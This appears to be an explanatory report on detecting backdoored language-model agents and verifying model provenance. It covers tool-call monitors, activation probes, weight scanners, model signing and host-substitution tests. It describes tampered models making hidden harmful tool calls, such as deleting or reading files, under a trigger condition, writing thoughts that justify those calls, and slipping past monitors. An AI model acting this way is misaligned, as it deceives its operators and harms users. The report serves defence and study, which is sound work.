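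| Weight comparison | The base weights and the means to train a clean counterpart | Model hubs and safety teams | Tampered models had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean counterpart | Model hubs and safety teams | Didn't separate tampered from clean models |

These results cover one model family, one condition and one kind of harmful call, and both models are far smaller than the ones behind leading coding agents. The results prove that an unchanged harness can carry a tampered model's call, because one working example is enough, but we can't use them to estimate how well the checks would work against other models. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, found that behaviour of this kind can carry over from one coding harness to others.

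### Comparing an agent's plan with its actions

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way of inspecting an agent's calls. The method, ReAgent, applies to agents that write a thought before each action, as in ReAct, and checks at every step whether the action fits the thought. If the agent writes that it needs to find a file and then runs a command that deletes one, ReAgent raises an alarm.

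A tampered model might also write a thought that justifies the harmful action. ReAgent therefore has the model infer the user's request from all its thoughts at the end of the task. It then compares this reconstructed request with the real one. If the agent planned to delete files, the reconstructed request should mention deletion, which the user never asked for.

The researchers tested ReAgent on three tampered models doing three kinds of task. For each, they tried one backdoor that affected only the actions and another that also affected the thoughts. The ranges below cover all the models and both kinds of backdoor.

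| Task | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system commands | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database queries | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

ReAgent did much better than the other defences in the comparison. One that sampled several responses and checked whether they agreed missed 52% to 94% of harmful actions. Another, further training on ordinary conversations, left a database agent's backdoor working at least 93% of the time. Asking the model to explain its verdicts cut ReAgent's false alarms from 38% to 6% in one test.

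ReAgent still missed as many as 48% of harmful actions, and its false alarms in online shopping were common enough to annoy users. It also compares requests only after the agent has finished, so it can report that a file was deleted but can't prevent the deletion. The researchers acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when a harmful action is a plausible way of doing what the user asked. For example, if someone asks for shoes and the agent unfairly favours one brand, the purchase still matches the request.

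ReAgent also uses the suspect model to check itself. This makes it easy to install, but the same tampered weights produce the action, the thought, the reconstruction and the verdict. The researchers assume that the model can still analyse its own behaviour properly. The Armada monitor doesn't need this assumption because its judge is a separate model, although an operator then has to trust the judge's weights.

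### Reading a model's internal activity

A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a token. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest version, the activations form a list $h$, and the probe calculates a score

$$s=w\cdot h+b,$$

where training has set the numbers $w$ and $b$ so that normal and harmful behaviour get different scores.

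In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested probes on models they had built with backdoors for study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting text that didn't contain the trigger.

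Microsoft's researchers object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender won't have. The result with generic pairs partly answers this, since it shows that a defender may be able to build a probe without them. But the probe can't raise an alarm until the backdoor's condition occurs, so it is more like a tool-call monitor than a scan before deployment, except that it needs access to the model's activations while the agent runs. The backdoors in the 2024 models were also made by the researchers who studied them, and other backdoors may not leave such a clear signal.

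*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German under a certain condition. Features of the models' activations distinguished prompts with the condition from other prompts almost perfectly. But some features that detected the condition did not control the switch, while removing certain others suppressed it. Deleting a feature because it detects the condition well might therefore leave the backdoor working.

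Finding the condition that triggers a known behaviour is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that a defender already knows the harmful action and wants to find out when it occurs. They studied conditions defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string, and their methods recovered these conditions in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a tampered model to state its own trigger. A defender would still need to test any trigger the model named, because the answer also comes from suspect weights.

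### Scanning published weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models. It starts with the model's files and no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It doesn't train anything, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations. Models tend to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor, so some continuations reproduce those examples.
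2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before some ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its usual answer becomes unlikely, and its output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures this last effect:

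$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $H=\log 4\approx1.39$. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $H$ falls to about 0.17. A string that causes such a drop for many unrelated questions is worth investigating.

The researchers tested 47 tampered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

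Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms among 13 independent models would still be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%. At that rate, a hub that scanned 10,000 clean uploads would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them. The true rate may be much lower, but measuring it would require scanning many more clean models.

Microsoft's scanner detected 83% of the tampered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner that searches for the hidden output and 42% for another earlier one that needs the hidden behaviour specified in advance. The comparison with the 77% figure may not be exact, because the paper lists 12 Llama models and no whole number out of 12 gives 77%, whereas 10 out of 13 does. Microsoft's researchers also built most of the test models.

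The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour holds for the first three steps but less clearly for the fourth. To decide whether a candidate had changed the answers, the researchers used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. They say others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour. Scanning an agent would require a test for unrequested tool calls, which their experiments didn't include. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

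Other methods don't require the scanner to find a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model with a backdoor that another team had published. The method's top-ranked prompts were close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. A human could investigate these prompts further, but an automatic scanner that detects only the behaviour itself would miss them. Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel, which compares weights, searches for triggers, probes activations and inspects outputs in context.

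### Calls or weights

For most operators, inspecting calls is the better place to start. They can do it with a hosted model, whose weights they can't see, and they don't need to guess the condition. Testing before deployment can miss a rare condition, but a monitor is already running when the condition occurs. It can also stop a harmful call that has another cause, such as a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Sandboxes and approvals still matter because they limit the damage from calls the monitor misses.

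*SilentCall* argues that monitoring an agent's calls adds little burden. The computing requirements support this, since the classifier takes milliseconds and the judge is a small model with 2 billion parameters. But the false alarms are a larger burden, and there is little evidence on detection. Before relying on a monitor, an operator should test it on many kinds of harmful call and on a few weeks of the agent's real work.

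A hub can scan a model's weights once and warn everyone before they download it, while a monitor protects only the operators who install it. If the scanner recovers a trigger, others can verify it by running the model. But a clean result doesn't mean much yet, because Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors of the kind it handles best, and its published tests didn't include tool calls.

Inspecting tool calls also can't catch a false summary of a file that the agent was right to read. To catch it, someone has to check the summary against the file, or a scan has to find the backdoor in the weights.

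## What checks on released and hosted models cover

Few operators train their own model, and many get it from someone other than the company that trained it. Google (2025) describes a typical application in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into a product. The teams may work for different companies, and they often pass the model on through a hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. An operator at the end of this chain needs to know whether its copy matches the one the developer released.

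### What a download contains

An open-weight model usually arrives as a folder of files.

| Part | Contents | Effect on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tables of numbers, often split over several large files | Determine the probability of every token in a call |
| Architecture settings | The sizes of the tables and how they fit together | Allow the serving engine to run the weights |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | Determines which integers the model receives for a tag |
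| Chat template | A short program | Determines how tool schemas and earlier calls appear in the prompt |
| Generation settings | Defaults such as the temperature | Affect how often improbable calls appear |

Anyone who passes the model on can change any of these. Fine-tuners change the weights, and other people compress them through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per number but only 4 GB at 4 bits, which may fit on a laptop. Repackagers also convert models for engines such as llama.cpp, often combining the weights, tokenizer and template in one file.

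Repackaging models in compressed form is mostly useful, legitimate work, but it makes tampering harder to check for. A compressed copy has a different hash from the original whether or not anyone tampered with it, so comparing it with the developer's hash can't reveal tampering. The operator can compare the file's hash with the repackager's, but a match shows only that it is the file the repackager published. To confirm that the file was made from the original, someone would have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and get the same result.

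### Hashes and signatures

A matching hash is reliable evidence only if the hash came from a trusted source. If an attacker can replace both the weights and the hash on a download page, the two will still match. Digital signatures deal with this by tying the hash to a key that the attacker doesn't have.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the first step. Software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the files and hashes in a manifest, $m$. The publisher then uses a private key to compute a signature $\sigma$, and anyone with the matching public key can run a check:

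$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma) = \text{valid or invalid}.$$

Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash of the file that contains it, so the hash no longer matches the manifest. If an attacker also edits the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. The manifest covers the whole folder, so the same check would catch a replaced tokenizer or chat template.

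In June 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a guide that sets out maturity levels for organisations adopting signing.

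OpenSSF lists several ways for publishers to sign models, including the public signing service Sigstore and self-signed certificates. A self-signed certificate shows that the holder of a particular key signed the model, but the user has to find out elsewhere whose key it is.

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the named party signed them. If a backdoor got into the weights during training, the publisher would have signed the backdoor too. The signature still helps an investigator, who can rule out the hub and the download and focus on what happened before signing. But if a fine-tuner or repackager changes the model, the original signature no longer covers the result, and anyone relying on a new signature has to trust whoever made the change.

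### Weights files without code

Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. The safetensors format, now common on Hugging Face, prevents this. A safetensors file starts with a list of its tables that gives each one's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory, so there are no instructions to run.

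That protects the computer while it loads the model. It doesn't restrict the tool calls the model writes afterwards, because the harness supplies the code that runs them. A malware scanner that examines tampered weights will correctly report that they contain no code.

Some releases also include Python files for an unusual architecture, and many loaders run these only if the user agrees. Agreeing brings back the risk of malicious code running at load time, which safetensors removed, though a reviewer can read the Python.

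A reviewer can also read a chat template. Most are short enough to compare line by line with the developer's version, and the reviewer can run the same conversation through both and compare the resulting prompts. An altered template can add hidden instructions to every prompt, so it deserves the same scrutiny as other code. Comparing two sets of weights number by number is just as easy, but it doesn't show which tool calls have become more likely.

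### One model from many hosts

Running a large open model takes expensive hardware. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the official guide for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, specifies at least 16 data-centre GPUs for a standard long-context set-up. Most people therefore send their requests to a hosting company. The host has the model files and can verify their signatures, but the customer sees only a model name. *Ventor-QTest* points out that customers get no cryptographic evidence that the name is accurate.

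Customers often have many hosts to choose from. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. They also found that hosts of the same models varied in speed, maximum context length and the way they reported errors. (The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so such differences are good for its business.)

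Moonshot began comparing hosts after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. The method in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is to send the same 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If both call a tool on $TP$ requests, only the host's model does on $FP$, and only Moonshot's does on $FN$, the score is

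$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The second measure is the share of the host's tool-calling replies that fit the tool's schema.

In a test of Kimi K2 0905, the September 2025 version, the model called a tool on 1,274 requests when run on Moonshot's service and on 1,325 when run on vLLM. The published precision implies that about 1,086 requests were in both groups, so $FP = 239$, $FN = 188$ and $F_1 = 2172/2599$, or 83.6%. That is about as high as a score can get, because sampling makes the model's decisions vary from run to run. Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when Moonshot repeated the test on it. Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable for this model.

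The latest host-by-host results that Moonshot has published appear to be from 15 November 2025, so they are over a year old and cover models it has since replaced. The table shows some of the results for Kimi K2 0905.

| Where the model ran | Agreement on when to call ($F_1$) | Requests with a tool call | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 84% on average | 1,274 | 100% |
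| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM, unmodified | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Ten of the 12 hosting companies reached the 80% threshold. For a second model, Kimi K2 Thinking, 9 of 11 reached a 73% threshold, and 83% to 100% of their calls fit the schema. A customer who changed hosts could therefore get noticeably different tool calls from a model with the same name. At Nebius, for example, the model called a tool about half as often as at Moonshot.

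The comparison could still miss a tampered model. The first measure checks whether the model called a tool, and the second checks only the form of the call. Neither compares the chosen tool or its arguments with Moonshot's, so a reply that opened both `notes.txt` and `salary.txt` would score the same as one that opened `notes.txt` alone.

### Innocent causes of different tool calls

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer traced why Kimi K2 had at first done so badly on that engine. The first run produced only 218 valid calls, against more than 1,200 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

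1. The prompt stopped after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template could add the marker, but it didn't openly declare the option for doing so, and vLLM ignores undeclared options as a security precaution.
2. vLLM converted empty messages in the history into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. The model sometimes wrote a call's ID as `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. The parser couldn't find the function's name in the shorter form and discarded the call.

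Moonshot corrected the template, and a repeat of the test produced 1,007 valid calls (the post also gives the figure as 971). The faults were in the template, not the weights, so the developer could find them by comparing a correct prompt with a faulty one. Reading the weights would not have revealed them.

More than 300 calls still failed. Many named tools that appeared in the conversation history but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service uses constrained decoding to prevent such calls, and vLLM didn't at the time. This probably explains much of the pattern in the November results, where between 72% and 73% of calls from each of four hosts fit the schema, close to the figures for unmodified vLLM and SGLang.

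Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes other faults the host found while preparing the later Kimi K2.5 for customers. Under heavy load, about one time in a hundred, the model produced its end marker in the middle of its reasoning and never reached the tool call. Some customers' software also sent an empty reasoning field with earlier messages, which the template turned into the word "none" in the prompt. Fireworks, which is advertising its service, says it matched Moonshot's own results after its fixes.

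Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong sampling settings. The post announced a broader test, released with Kimi K2.6, that still compares tool calls but also checks settings, images, long outputs and coding. The long outputs are meant to expose memory faults and compression damage that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the post gives scores only for its own service.

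### Testing which model a host is running

Other researchers test whether a host is running the model it names. The *DiFR* method has the host's model always pick its most probable token, then measures how well its choices match those of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) applied this to about 500,000 tokens from each of several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found substantial differences between them. A poor match can come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference in the tokenizer or template.

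A customer can also check for changes to the template by comparing token counts. Hosts usually report the number of tokens in each prompt for billing, and anyone with the official tokenizer and template can calculate the expected number. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentProv* for 75 services available through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. The counts for 44% of the services didn't match the official template.

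Nine services consistently added tokens, which the researchers interpret as hidden system prompts. But five of them added only one token, which could be as minor as a repeated start marker. The largest addition was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two of instructions. Counting tokens also can't detect a change that leaves the count the same.

*AgentProv*'s main test compares tool choices. It gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well under names such as `create_event` and `schedule_meeting`. Models have stable preferences among such tools, presumably from training. The full test uses 20 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. If the trusted copy picks tool $a$ in task $k$ with frequency $p_k(a)$ and the host's model picks it with frequency $q_k(a)$, the distance between them is

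$$T = \frac{1}{20^2}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\sum_a \bigl(p_k(a)-q_k(a)\bigr)^2.$$

To test whether $T$ is larger than chance would produce, the software mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. It rejects the host's model if $T$ is larger than 95% of the random distances.

The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs of different models and never rejected a model compared with itself. When Wang and colleagues changed only the hidden system prompt, the test wrongly rejected the model in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 10 of 15 for an earlier method that compares text. A full test takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than a dollar.

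Seven of nine hosted models on OpenRouter passed. The two failures don't prove that the hosts had substituted another model. One was the service that added 25 tokens, and in a separate experiment, compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits was enough to make it fail. Passing doesn't rule out substitution either, because the test accepted a mixture in which half the answers came from GPT-4o and half from the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

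Wang and colleagues didn't try the test on models with backdoors. The test might reject a backdoored model, because the training that adds a backdoor could also shift the model's usual preferences between tools. But harmless fine-tuning can shift them too. A tampered model that kept its usual preferences would pass unless one of the 20 tasks contained the trigger.

The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three of them, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. Of the 24 model services tested, 11 failed a test that identifies models by how they answer chosen questions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a match with another model supports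 a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or establish what the seller intended.

### The record of real cases

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a tool-calling model in ordinary use. Researchers made the tampered models in *SilentCall*, and most of those in Microsoft's scanner tests, for study. Security researchers have found malicious files on public model hubs, but those attacks relied on code that ran when someone loaded the file. The resellers' customers may well have received the wrong model, but substituting one model for another is different from altering a model to act on a hidden condition.

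The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a team scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models and found nothing, using a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for those that produce a fixed sentence. At 95% confidence, the share of tampered models could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{1000 \times 0.88} \approx 0.34\%,$$

or 3,400 in every million. A mere absence of reports supports a much weaker conclusion, because nobody knows how many models people have examined, or how carefully. It is no evidence that tampering is common, either.

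A real case of tampering could also be mistaken for a model error or a prompt injection. To confirm tampering, an investigator would need the weights, a condition that reliably triggers the behaviour, and evidence that someone put the behaviour there deliberately. If the model is hosted, the host may have replaced the weights by the time anyone asks for them.
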